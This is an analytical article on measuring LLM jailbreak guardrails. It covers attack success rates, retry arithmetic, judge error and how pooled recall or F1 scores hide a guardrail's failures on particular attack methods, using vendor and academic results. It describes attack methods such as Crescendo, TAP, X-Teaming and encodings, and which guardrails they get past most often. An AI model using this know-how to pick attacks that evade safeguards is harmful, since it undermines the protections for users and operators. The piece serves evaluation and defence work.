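That condition is hard to meet. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) ran several detectors on about 1,000 harmless conversations that people had shared online. One detector falsely flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the conversations, depending on which of two versions of a benchmark was used to set its threshold. Two other detectors flagged none with either version.

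A false positive rate therefore needs a unit as much as recall does. Hu and colleagues' detector has a false positive rate of 2.8% per conversation. A guardrail with a rate of 1% per turn would wrongly flag 8.6% of benign nine-turn conversations, assuming turns are independent. Nine turns is about the average length in their benchmark.

### How repeated attempts add up

The same arithmetic helps an attacker who can retry. Let m be the chance that the guardrail misses one attempt. It catches a single attempt with probability 1 − m, and it catches all of K independent attempts with probability (1 − m)ᴷ. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

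1 − (1 − m)ᴷ.

| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

A guardrail with 95% recall thus lets at least one of 50 attempts through about 92% of the time. That figure equals the attacker's success rate only if the target model always complies with what gets through. If it complies a quarter of the time, as in the invented test earlier, each attempt has a 1.25% chance of success, and at least one of 50 succeeds about 47% of the time.

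The formula is valid only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and neither condition holds in general. Many guardrails return the same verdict for the same text, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked prompt and has to vary the wording. Attempts by an adaptive attacker like TAP depend on earlier failures, and if the attacker learns from them, later attempts succeed more often than the formula predicts. A provider can also limit the number of attempts by banning accounts.

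Goals also differ in difficulty, so putting the average miss rate into the formula overstates attack success, even if the attempts at each goal are independent. With an average miss rate of 5%, 50 attempts reach the 92% of goals given above only if every goal gets through 5% of the time. If half the goals get through 10% of the time and the other half never do, 50 attempts reach about 50% of goals. If 5% of goals always get through and the rest never do, retrying adds nothing.

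Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by letting each goal have its own success rate. They assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of goals broken is then approximately

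1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N⁻ᵅ,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. With one common success rate, every further attempt shrinks the share of unbroken goals by the same factor. Here the share shrinks more and more slowly, because the easy goals fall first. With α = 0.5, an attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve it.

Estimating each goal's success rate separately from a small test errs in the opposite direction, by underestimating how often attacks succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts per goal and puts each goal's observed rate into the K-attempts formula. A goal with no successes gets a rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never be broken, although its true rate might be 1 in 500. Across twelve combinations of attack, target and judge, Feng and colleagues found that this method underestimated the true success rate at 1,000 attempts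 by 12.0 percentage points on average and never overestimated it. Their own method was off by 1.7 points.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained attack program, with one attempt each. The random attack was ahead by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

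The Beta distribution doesn't suit every attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some goals broke on almost every one of 100 draws, while many others never broke. Modeling these results required a separate group of goals with a success rate of exactly zero, and a single Beta curve still didn't fit the rest. Including this group makes a large difference for a persistent attacker, because predicted success then levels off as attempts increase instead of approaching 100%. A test of 100 attempts can't show whether a particular goal belongs in the zero group, since a goal that never breaks in the test could still have a success rate of up to about 3%.

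### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues give a general account of why such numbers are hard to compare. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for a wider population of patients. To say which probability it estimates, a tester has to specify:

- the threat model, including what the attacker knows and may do;
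- the population of goals that the test goals represent;
- the criterion for success, for which the judge stands in;
- the aggregation rule, which turns the results of several attempts into one result per goal.

Two ASRs with different specifications can both be accurate without being comparable, like a two-year survival rate for one treatment and a three-year rate for another.

The rule for combining attempts can by itself reverse a result. The usual rule counts a goal as broken if any attempt succeeds, which fits an attacker who needs the answer only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter rule, where every attempt must succeed, as a measure of how reliable an attack is. If each of five independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, the goal has a 96.9% chance of counting as broken under the usual rule and a 3.1% chance under the stricter one.

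Chouldechova and colleagues' main case is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One, GCG, searches for a string of characters to append to a request. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The reported ASRs were 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation. But GCG got one answer per goal, using the string it had reached after 500 steps, while Generation Exploitation got eight answers at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392. If each try at a goal had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent tries would be 0.98. They suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

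They then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the output very random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges weren't identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

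Some of the requests were also barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten political activities requests a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. This probably raises the ASR of both the plain requests and the jailbreaks. The experiment still gives good reason to require that any attack with a large budget beat plain repetition with the same budget.

Even when the specifications match, judge error can distort the comparison. Let α now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. For a single attempt per goal, the expected result is

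expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.50, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures follow if the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to correct the measured ASR. A tester who knows both the TPR and the FPR can recover the true rate as (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.50 for each system.

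A judge's error rates can differ between attacks as well as between systems. For example, attacks that append gibberish may provoke odd answers that a judge mistakes for compliance. False successes also build up over repeated attempts, as described in the first section, and add to the distortion.

### The same attacks under different rules

*MT-JailBench* measures how much budgets and judges matter. It compares five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests and four target models, without external guardrails. Three of the attacks are Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker. The other two are Chain of Attack, which steers the conversation step by step toward its goal, and Foot-In-The-Door, which asks for gradually larger concessions.

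With the abundant budget, each attack ran as its inventors had configured it, with up to 50 exchanges per goal. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers also scored the results of the abundant runs in two ways, first with each attack's own judge and then by requiring three judges to agree. A final comparison combined the limited budget with the three judges. The ASRs on GPT-4o were:

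| Attack | Abundant, own judge | Limited, own judge | Abundant, three judges | Limited, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Across all four models, the largest drop from a smaller budget was 35.9 points, for ActorBreaker on Llama 3 70B. Crescendo's score hardly changed, and its small gain on GPT-4o is probably noise. Requiring all three judges to agree had a larger effect, lowering Foot-In-The-Door's score by 69.2 points on both GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

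Crescendo ranked fourth of five on GPT-4o under the original conditions but first under the strictest ones. It also led on both Llama models, while X-Teaming led on GPT-5 with 25.2% to Crescendo's 18.3%. With 159 goals, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so Crescendo's lead over X-Teaming on any one model could be chance. The drops for Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door are far too large to be chance.

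The last column can understate the strength of each attack. Three judges who must agree will reject some real successes. If each independently recognised 90% of them, all three would agree on only 73%. An adaptive attack also uses a judge to decide when to stop. If that judge is lenient, the attack may stop at a half-useful answer that stricter judges reject, when it could have used its remaining turns to get a better one. Rescoring old conversations can't show how Foot-In-The-Door would have done with a stricter judge guiding it.

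Which attack works best against a system depends partly on the rules of the test. GPT-4o is most vulnerable to Chain of Attack when each attack keeps its own budget and judge, but to Crescendo when all five attacks share a limited budget and three judges.

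## What a pooled score can hide: the arithmetic

A tester who applies the same unit, budget and judge to every attack method must still decide how much each method counts toward the combined score.

Let w be a method's share of the attack items in a test, and r the guardrail's recall on that method. With three methods, the pooled recall is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃,

where the shares add up to one. More methods simply add more terms. Because R is a weighted mean, it can't be lower than the guardrail's recall on its worst method, and it equals that recall only if the guardrail does equally well on all of them.

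How much worse the worst method can be depends on its share. Take a single method with share w and recall r. The other methods make up 1 − w of the items, and the guardrail can at best catch all of those, so they contribute at most 1 − w to R. The rest of R must come from the method in question, which gives

r ≥ max(0, (R − (1 − w)) / w).

If a guardrail misses 15% of all attacks, and all the misses come from a method that makes up 30% of the attacks, then it misses half of that method's attacks. If the method makes up 15% or less, the guardrail could miss all of them. In general, a guardrail with a pooled recall of R can have zero recall on any single method whose share of the attacks is at most 1 − R.

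Political scientists have used this bound since 1953 to study how groups vote. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, give the example of a precinct where the analyst knows a candidate's share of the vote and the proportion of black voters, but not how black voters voted. The bound gives the possible range for the candidate's share of the black vote. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, prove that the range can't be narrowed without further information, and note that it is often wide. Election analysts have to accept that range because ballots are secret, but a guardrail tester has the result for every item and can publish the recall for each method.

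Real detectors can come very close to the bound. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests with Llama-3 as the target model, the detector that follows a prompt through the model's layers averaged 74.2% recall across twelve equally weighted attack methods, but it caught only 1 of the 500 prompts from one of them.

### A leaderboard with one score per guardrail

GuardionAI, a company that sells a guardrail called ModernGuard, publishes a leaderboard of such products. In March 2026, GuardionAI's *Runtime Guardrail & LLM Security Benchmark* gave each guardrail a single F1 score, and a more detailed table from GuardionAI added the figures behind it:

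| Guardrail | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard (GuardionAI) | 86.3% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| Prompt Shield (Microsoft Azure) | 43.0% | 93.5% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | 18.7% | 76.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | 10.8% | 96.3% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

The test used three attack methods: Crescendo, TAP and "zero-shot" prompts, which are single adversarial messages with no earlier conversation. GuardionAI calls zero-shot prompts the simplest form of attack. It doesn't publish recall by method or the number of items from each, so the table can't show whether ModernGuard's 84.6% recall holds for all three. The bound shows how low its recall on one method could be:

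| Method's share of the attack items | Lowest possible recall on that method |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69.2% |
| 33.3% (equal shares) | 53.8% |
| 20% | 23.0% |
| 15% | 0% |

The test also covers 30 categories of attack. If these are equally large, ModernGuard could have missed every attack in four of them. If each attack method has an equal share of the test, Prompt Shield's recall on any one method could be anywhere from 0% to 84%.

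These are only bounds, and ModernGuard may well catch about 85% of each kind of attack. Nothing in the table suggests that it does badly on Crescendo or TAP, but the table doesn't rule that out.

There are other reasons to read the ranking cautiously. GuardionAI describes its benchmarks as independent but ranks its own product first. It ran all the products at medium to medium-high sensitivity, which produced false positive rates from 0.3% to 16.3%, so the recall figures are not compared at the same false positive rate. The product with the highest recall also has the highest false positive rate.

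GuardionAI's model card for a newer version, *ModernGuard-1*, partly contradicts its leaderboard. The card repeats the older F1 scores but labels the precision and recall figures "English" and "Multilingual". The leaderboard's labels are probably right, because the F1 score of 86.3% is the harmonic mean of 88.1% and 84.6%. The card also lists a miss rate of 8.9% for Prompt Shield, while the leaderboard lists 72.1%. Only the leaderboard's figure is consistent with a recall of 27.9%.

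### F1 changes with the share of attacks

Recall depends on the mix of attack methods. F1 depends on that mix too, and also on how many of the test items are attacks at all. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives a formula for F1 at any such proportion. If π is the share of attacks among all test items, R the recall and f the false positive rate, the formula can be rearranged as

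F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)f).

GuardionAI doesn't state π, but its other figures imply it. If P is precision, then

π / (1 − π) = [P / (1 − P)] × (f / R).

For ModernGuard, the right-hand side is 1.43, so about 59% of the test items are attacks. The same calculation gives between 55% and 59% for the other three rows.

Few real services receive mostly attacks. The next table keeps each product's recall and false positive rate fixed and changes only the share of attacks, π. The last column gives the F1 of a filter that blocks everything, which is 2π / (1 + π).

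| Share of attacks | ModernGuard | Prompt Shield | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 59% | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

When attacks make up 59% of the items, blocking every message would earn an F1 of 0.74 and second place on the leaderboard, far ahead of the products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Prompt Shield overtakes ModernGuard when the share of attacks drops below about 4%, and at 1% ModernGuard's F1 is 0.09.

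If 1% of requests were attacks, a figure used only for illustration, 10,000 requests would include 100 attacks. ModernGuard would catch about 85 of them and flag about 1,614 harmless requests, while Prompt Shield would catch 28 and flag 238. ModernGuard would therefore block about 24 more harmless requests for each additional attack it caught. That might be acceptable for a bank but not for a homework helper.

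The proportion of attacks differs a good deal between vendors' tests. NeuralTrust, another guardrail vendor, tests jailbreak detection on 10,800 jailbreaks and 10,800 harmless items, so half are attacks. In *Gate AI*, the vendor evaluation mentioned earlier, a filter that flags everything would have an F1 of 84.44%, which implies that about 73% of the items are attacks. A guardrail with ModernGuard's recall and false positive rate would score 0.84 at NeuralTrust's proportion and 0.89 at *Gate AI*'s.

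F1 scores from different tests are hard to compare, even for one company's product. GuardionAI's *The AI Firewall SDK* reports an F1 of 0.97 for a version of ModernGuard on 50,000 prompts in eight languages, compared with 0.86 on the leaderboard. The attacks and harmless texts differ between the two tests, and the versions may too, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

Averaging the F1 for attacks with the F1 for harmless items doesn't remove the problem. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing metrics for automatic judges, points out that each F1 score still depends on the proportion of attacks. *GuardrailAgent* weights the two scores by class size, so its weights depend on that proportion too.

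*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows mathematically that when F1 is weighted by class size, a mistake can even raise the score. Suppose a guardrail flags every prompt in a test set of 10 attacks and 20 harmless prompts. Its weighted F1 is 0.167. If the test set gains an eleventh attack and the guardrail misses it, the weighted F1 rises to 0.173, because attacks, the only class with a nonzero F1, now carry more weight. This can happen only when the score is already low, so it mainly concerns weak guardrails.

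Balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of attacks. It is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the guardrail correctly allows, and *SALLIE* reports it alongside F1. ModernGuard gets 0.84, Prompt Shield 0.63 and the filter that blocks everything 0.50. But the recall term still pools all the attack methods, so balanced accuracy can hide poor performance on one method, just as F1 can.

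### Weighting by item or by method

Pooling all the attacks gives each attack the same weight, so a method with many attacks dominates the result. Computing recall for each method and then averaging gives each method the same weight. Machine-learning papers call the first approach micro-averaging and the second macro-averaging.

*SALLIE* computes its overall F1 by item, from counts pooled across all its test datasets. *Gate AI* reports both kinds of average, but its groups are 16 source datasets rather than attack methods. At the vendor's chosen threshold, its detector has a recall of 95.4% by item and 92.7% by dataset.

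The gap arises because the detector does worse on some of the smaller datasets. Its two lowest F1 scores, 74.6% and 80.2%, come from datasets of 400 and 125 items. Together these make up about 4% of the 12,111 test items, so they hardly affect the pooled F1 of 97.4%. The detector could have missed every attack in the 125-item dataset and still had a pooled recall of 95.4%. Readers can tell that it caught at least 67% of those attacks only because *Gate AI* publishes the F1 for each dataset, and an F1 of 80.2% requires at least that recall.

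The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. Take two invented guardrails with the same false positive rate, and a test with 800 fixed prompts, 100 Crescendo conversations and 100 TAP attacks:

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on 800 fixed prompts | 95% | 80% |
| Recall on 100 Crescendo attacks | 40% | 70% |
| Recall on 100 TAP attacks | 30% | 60% |
| **Average by item** | **83%** | **77%** |
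| **Average by method** | **55%** | **70%** |

Guardrail A is 15 points better on the fixed prompts and 30 points worse on each of the other methods, so it has the higher pooled score whenever fixed prompts get more than two-thirds of the weight. They get 80% if every item counts equally, which puts A ahead, but only a third if every method counts equally, which puts A behind.

This also happens with real measurements. Tehabsim and colleagues' layer-following detector does slightly better on Llama-2 than on Vicuna when scored by method (57.0% vs. 55.4%), but worse when scored by prompt (51% vs. 55%).

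A score weighted by method depends on what the tester counts as a method. Suppose the tester sorts the 800 fixed prompts into five techniques, such as role-play and encoded text, and each guardrail does equally well on all five. Relabelling the prompts turns three methods into seven and puts Guardrail A ahead again, by 77.9% to 75.7%, although the results on each prompt are the same. Tehabsim and colleagues' twelve methods include three versions of one persuasion attack that differ only in the model that wrote the prompts. On Llama-3, those three versions get a quarter of the weight if the score is weighted by method, but less than 3% if it is weighted by prompt.

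Weighting by item has a similar weakness, because the number of items depends on what the tester counts as one. If the tester counts each query that TAP sends instead of each attack goal, TAP's share of the test can be many times larger.

### Raising the score with easy prompts

A vendor can use item weighting to improve a score without improving the product. Suppose the vendor of Guardrail A tests it on 100 attacks from each method. The guardrail catches 95 fixed prompts, 40 Crescendo attacks and 30 TAP attacks, so its pooled recall is 55%. The vendor then adds 700 fixed prompts of the same kind. The guardrail catches 95% of those, and its pooled recall rises to 83%. It still misses 60% of the Crescendo attacks and 70% of the TAP attacks.

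F1 rises mostly because the mix of attacks is easier, and slightly because attacks make up a larger share of the test. With 300 harmless prompts and a false positive rate of 10%, the additional attacks raise Guardrail A's F1 from 0.67 to 0.89. If the vendor also adds 700 harmless prompts, so that attacks remain half of the test, F1 rises only to 0.86.

There is no fixed limit to this. If a test has N attacks and a pooled recall of R, a vendor who wants a recall of T needs to add

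N × (T − R) / (1 − T)

prompts that the guardrail always catches. To get from 55% to 90% on the original 300 attacks takes 1,050 of them.

A test can end up like this without any intention to mislead. Published lists contain thousands of ready-made prompts, while each TAP attack requires a search that queries a target model many times. A tester who collects as many attacks as the budget allows will probably end up with mostly fixed prompts. GuardionAI's published figures leave out how many of the attacks were zero-shot prompts, so readers can't tell whether this happened in its test.

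The false positive rate has the same weakness. Adding harmless prompts that no guardrail would flag, such as questions about the weather, lowers the rate but leaves F1 unchanged, because F1 does not count harmless prompts that a guardrail correctly allows.

### When pooling does no harm

If a guardrail has the same recall on every attack method, the pooled recall equals that figure under any weights. But a reader can know the recalls are equal only if the tester has measured each method separately, and in that case the tester might as well publish the separate results.

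Pooling also ranks two guardrails correctly if one has higher recall on every method, as long as both have the same false positive rate and face the same attacks. No choice of weights can then reverse the order, though the pooled scores may still exaggerate or understate the gap.

A pooled score is also useful when the mix of attacks in the test matches the mix in actual use. If 80% of the attacks on a service are fixed prompts, and Crescendo and TAP make up 10% each, Guardrail A will catch about 83% of all attacks. An operator can use that figure to estimate how many attacks will get past the filter, but it is a poor guide to how well the guardrail stops someone who chooses TAP.

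Matching a test to real use is difficult. Lakera, another vendor, has a benchmark of 3,007 inputs in which the ratio of harmless to malicious inputs is close to what the company observes in practice. Because F1 depends on the share of attacks, a realistic ratio makes the score more representative, at least for services like those of Lakera's customers. The mix of attack methods is harder to observe, because an operator's records are likely to undercount the attacks that its filter misses.

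The mix can also change in response to the guardrail. Suppose half of the people who send Guardrail A fixed prompts notice that TAP works better and switch to it. Fixed prompts then make up 40% of the attacks, Crescendo 10% and TAP 50%. Guardrail A's recall drops from 83% to 57%, although the guardrail has not changed. Guardrail B, which looked worse on the original mix, would catch 69%.

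## Guardrails measured method by method

Wang and colleagues published a separate result for every pairing of guardrail and attack method, so their data show how far an average can be from the worst result included in it. They tested nine guardrails in thirteen configurations, because three had both an input and an output version and a fourth ran with two different prompts. They used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, as targets because some of the guardrails need to read the target's internals.

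### Nine attack methods on one target model

Three of the nine attack methods are fixed lists: 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet (IJP), 315 harmful requests in Bengali (MultiJail) and the 600 ActorAttack items. Three more, GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack, adapt to the target model but not to the guardrail. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by mutation and selection, and DrAttack breaks a request into harmless-looking fragments. Every guardrail protecting the same model received the same prompts from these three methods, so they are static with respect to the guardrail.

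The last three, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, are adaptive. LLM-Fuzzer mutates human-written prompt templates, with up to 200 queries to the target. These three methods sent different prompts to different guardrails, which suggests that each guardrail was running while the attacker searched. But Wang and colleagues don't say what the attacker saw after a block, so it is unclear how much the attacker could learn about the guardrail.

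The table gives the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge, without a guardrail and with two of the thirteen configurations:

| Attack method | Items | No guardrail | GuardReasoner (input) | GradientCuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 1,000 | 7.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| MultiJail | 315 | 4.4% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| ActorAttack | 600 | 22.7% | 14.3% | 11.8% |
| GCG | 100 | 13.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
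| AutoDAN | 100 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DrAttack | 100 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| TAP | 100 | 13.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100 | 49.0% | 1.0% | 36.0% |
| X-Teaming | 100 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| **Average by method** | | **23.7%** | **13.5%** | **14.8%** |
| **Average by item** | 2,515 | **16.1%** | **7.9%** | **8.3%** |

The input version of GuardReasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, has the lowest average by method of all thirteen configurations. GradientCuff, which measures how sharply the target model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly, comes fourth.

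The guardrails rank differently against X-Teaming. GuardReasoner let 96 of the 100 attacks through and 92 succeeded, one more than with no guardrail. GradientCuff let 71 through and 64 succeeded. For the other twelve configurations, including GuardReasoner, the success rate was between 85% and 97%. X-Teaming was the most successful method against every configuration except SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles some of the characters in a prompt, where ActorAttack did slightly better. GuardReasoner is therefore the best guardrail by average attack success rate, but GradientCuff is the best when each guardrail is scored on the attack method that succeeds most often against it.

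The averages by item in the last row are recalculated from the published rates and the number of prompts in each set. They make GuardReasoner's weakness against X-Teaming even harder to see, because X-Teaming supplies only 4% of the items. Those items account for 92 of the 199 attacks that succeeded against GuardReasoner.

Wang and colleagues also combine average ASR, average pass rate, delay, memory use and false positive rate into one composite score. Prompt Guard, a small and fast classifier, ranks first, although it let through every X-Teaming and MultiJail attack on Llama-3 and 99.5% of the ActorAttack items. GuardReasoner's input version ranks last, mainly because it is slow and needs a lot of memory.

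The table is not enough to tell whether an attack has to be both adaptive and multi-turn to beat GuardReasoner. TAP, which is adaptive but single-turn, succeeded 3% of the time, and ActorAttack, which is multi-turn but static, succeeded 14.3% of the time. X-Teaming, which is both adaptive and multi-turn, did better, but it was also far stronger than the other two against the unguarded model, and it used a larger attacker model than TAP (Qwen2.5-32B rather than Vicuna-13B).

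The results on Vicuna help a little here, because the single-turn adaptive attacks were strong against that model. TAP succeeded 53% of the time with no guardrail and 5% with GuardReasoner, and LLM-Fuzzer's success rate fell from 82% to 4%. Adaptation alone evidently doesn't defeat this guardrail, at least with these two attack programs and these budgets.

### Does the reversal hold up?

GuardReasoner's lead on the average is 1.3 percentage points. If the results are independent samples, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Counted by item, the lead is 11 successful attacks out of 2,515. GradientCuff's lead against X-Teaming is 28 points with a margin of about 11, so it is unlikely to be chance. Both guardrails faced the same goals, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller.

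An adaptive attack has another source of error, because a second run can find different prompts. One comparison in Wang and colleagues' data suggests that this error can be large. On Vicuna, TAP succeeded 53% of the time without a filter for unnatural text and 83% of the time with it, even though the filter flagged none of TAP's prompts. A filter that flagged nothing can't have helped the attacker, and a 30-point gap is too large to be explained by the sample of 100 goals, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

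A 28-point gap based on single runs is therefore less certain than the margin of error implies. Still, GradientCuff blocked 29 of the X-Teaming attacks, and none of the other twelve configurations got below 85%, so its result is unlikely to be due to chance in one search.

GradientCuff's advantage may also come partly from raising more false alarms. It flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, the highest rate of any configuration. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it and GuardReasoner had nearly equal rates, roughly 10% each assuming the filter with the fewest false alarms had almost none. Wang and colleagues didn't match the false alarm rates, so the data can't show how GuardReasoner would do against X-Teaming if it were allowed as many false alarms as GradientCuff.

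The reversal does not hold when the target model is Vicuna. GuardReasoner's input version again has the lowest average, 15.6%, while GradientCuff's rises to 41.1%, but X-Teaming succeeds 94% of the time against GuardReasoner and 93% against GradientCuff. Wang and colleagues attribute GradientCuff's decline to its reliance on the target's own safety training, which is weaker in Vicuna.

All thirteen configurations have X-Teaming rates between 90% and 99% on Vicuna, too close together to distinguish most of them with 100 goals. Their averages range from 15.6% to 63.9%. An operator choosing a filter for Vicuna could see from the worst method's results that none of them stops X-Teaming, but would need the results for the other methods to choose among them.

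Even on Llama-3, the reversal depends on one attack method. Without X-Teaming, GuardReasoner's worst result is 14.3%, on ActorAttack, and GradientCuff's is 36%, on LLM-Fuzzer. GuardReasoner's output version would then have the best worst-case result, at 10.7%. A tester who left out X-Teaming, perhaps because it is expensive to run, would have found no significant conflict between the average and the worst case.

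### The same attacks in a second study

*HE-Guardrail*, a project that runs guardrails on encrypted text, repeated six of the nine attack sets on Llama-3-8B with a partly different group of filters. The encryption hardly matters for this comparison, since the filters reached the same verdict as their ordinary versions 99.7% of the time. The table shows the share of attacks that each filter let through:

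| Attack method | Llama Guard 3 | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 33.6% | 95.4% | 59.9% |
| GCG | 3.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| AutoDAN | 21.0% | 46.0% | 4.0% |
| DrAttack | 39.0% | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| MultiJail | 37.1% | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| ActorAttack | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| **Average by method** | **38.7%** | **77.0%** | **62.3%** |

GradSafe, which examines the target model's gradients, is the best of the three filters on AutoDAN and the worst on GCG, though both attacks search for prompts that break the target model. All three filters miss nearly every ActorAttack item. As on Vicuna, results on the attack that the filters handle worst show a shared weakness but give almost no basis for choosing a filter.

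Both studies tested GradSafe on this target model. Its pass rates on four single-turn attacks (IJP, GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack) are identical in the two studies, and its rates on a fifth, MultiJail, differ by less than one percentage point. On the multi-turn ActorAttack, however, Wang and colleagues report 86.3% and *HE-Guardrail* reports 99.8%. The most likely reason is that the two teams gave GradSafe the conversations in different forms, for example with or without the earlier turns.

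The success rates agree less well, even for the unguarded model. The IJP prompts succeeded 7.8% of the time in one study and 14.3% in the other, while ActorAttack succeeded 22.7% and 16.3% of the time. *HE-Guardrail* used a different judge and cut responses off at 200 tokens, and either could have changed the rates. The two methods' rates differ in opposite directions, so no single correction would make the results comparable.

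### Static attacks can hide a weakness too

A pooled score can hide a bad result even when every attack in the test is static and single-turn. *TRACE* tested 18 guardrails on 1,993 prompts, using ten attack strategies for the harmful ones. PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 on prompts, 91.2%, with a miss rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 9.1%. But its F1 was 4.6% on the subset of prompts disguised with a cipher or another encoding. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest F1 on that subset, 55.0%, but ranked twelfth overall with 73.1%.

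F1 depends on the share of harmful items, so the subset score needs careful interpretation. Two ShieldGemma guardrails of different sizes match each other's F1 on the encoded prompts in English, in Chinese and in both combined, as they would if both flagged every prompt. If they did, their score of 47.3% implies that about 31% of the subset is labelled harmful, compared with 57% of the full set of prompts.

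The lower share of harmful prompts explains very little of PolyGuard's drop in F1. With its overall recall and false positive rate, PolyGuard would still have an F1 of about 86% on such a subset. Its actual F1 there was 4.6%, which means it caught less than 10% of the prompts labelled harmful.

Llama Guard 3's first place is also less impressive because only four of the 18 guardrails beat the score that flagging everything would earn. The labels may also be unreliable. All the encoded prompts came from a collection of harmful ones, so if 69% are labelled safe, the three language models that labelled them probably failed to decode many of them. In that case, some of the "false alarms" on this subset may have been correct.

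*GuardrailAgent* gives a less dramatic example. This guardrail compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack strategies, then checks the target model's answer. With ChatGLM3-6B as the target, it detected 93.9% of attacks overall. That figure is the average of nine attack methods with 160 goals each:

| Attack method | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 |
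|---|---|---|
| AIM (role-play template) | 100% | 49.0% |
| Developer mode template | 100% | 64.8% |
| Base64 encoding | 98.1% | 100% |
| Encoding combined with other tricks | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.9% |
| GPTFuzz | 100% | 86.3% |
| GCG | 93.8% | 61.9% |
| TAP | 78.1% | 50.6% |
| PAIR | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| **Average** | **93.9%** | **72.0%** |

TAP and PAIR account for two-ninths of the attacks but 74 of the 88 that GuardrailAgent missed. With GPT-3.5 as the target, GuardrailAgent caught 94.0% of attacks overall and 70.0% of PAIR attacks. The average excludes a tenth source, a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote in real conversations. GuardrailAgent caught 87.5% of those.

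The paper attributes the weakness to how the attacks produce text. Prompts built from a fixed template resemble one another, so a few examples are enough to recognise the rest. PAIR and TAP rewrite each prompt repeatedly, which makes their prompts vary much more. PAIR was the hardest method to detect even though the library already contained PAIR prompts before the test.

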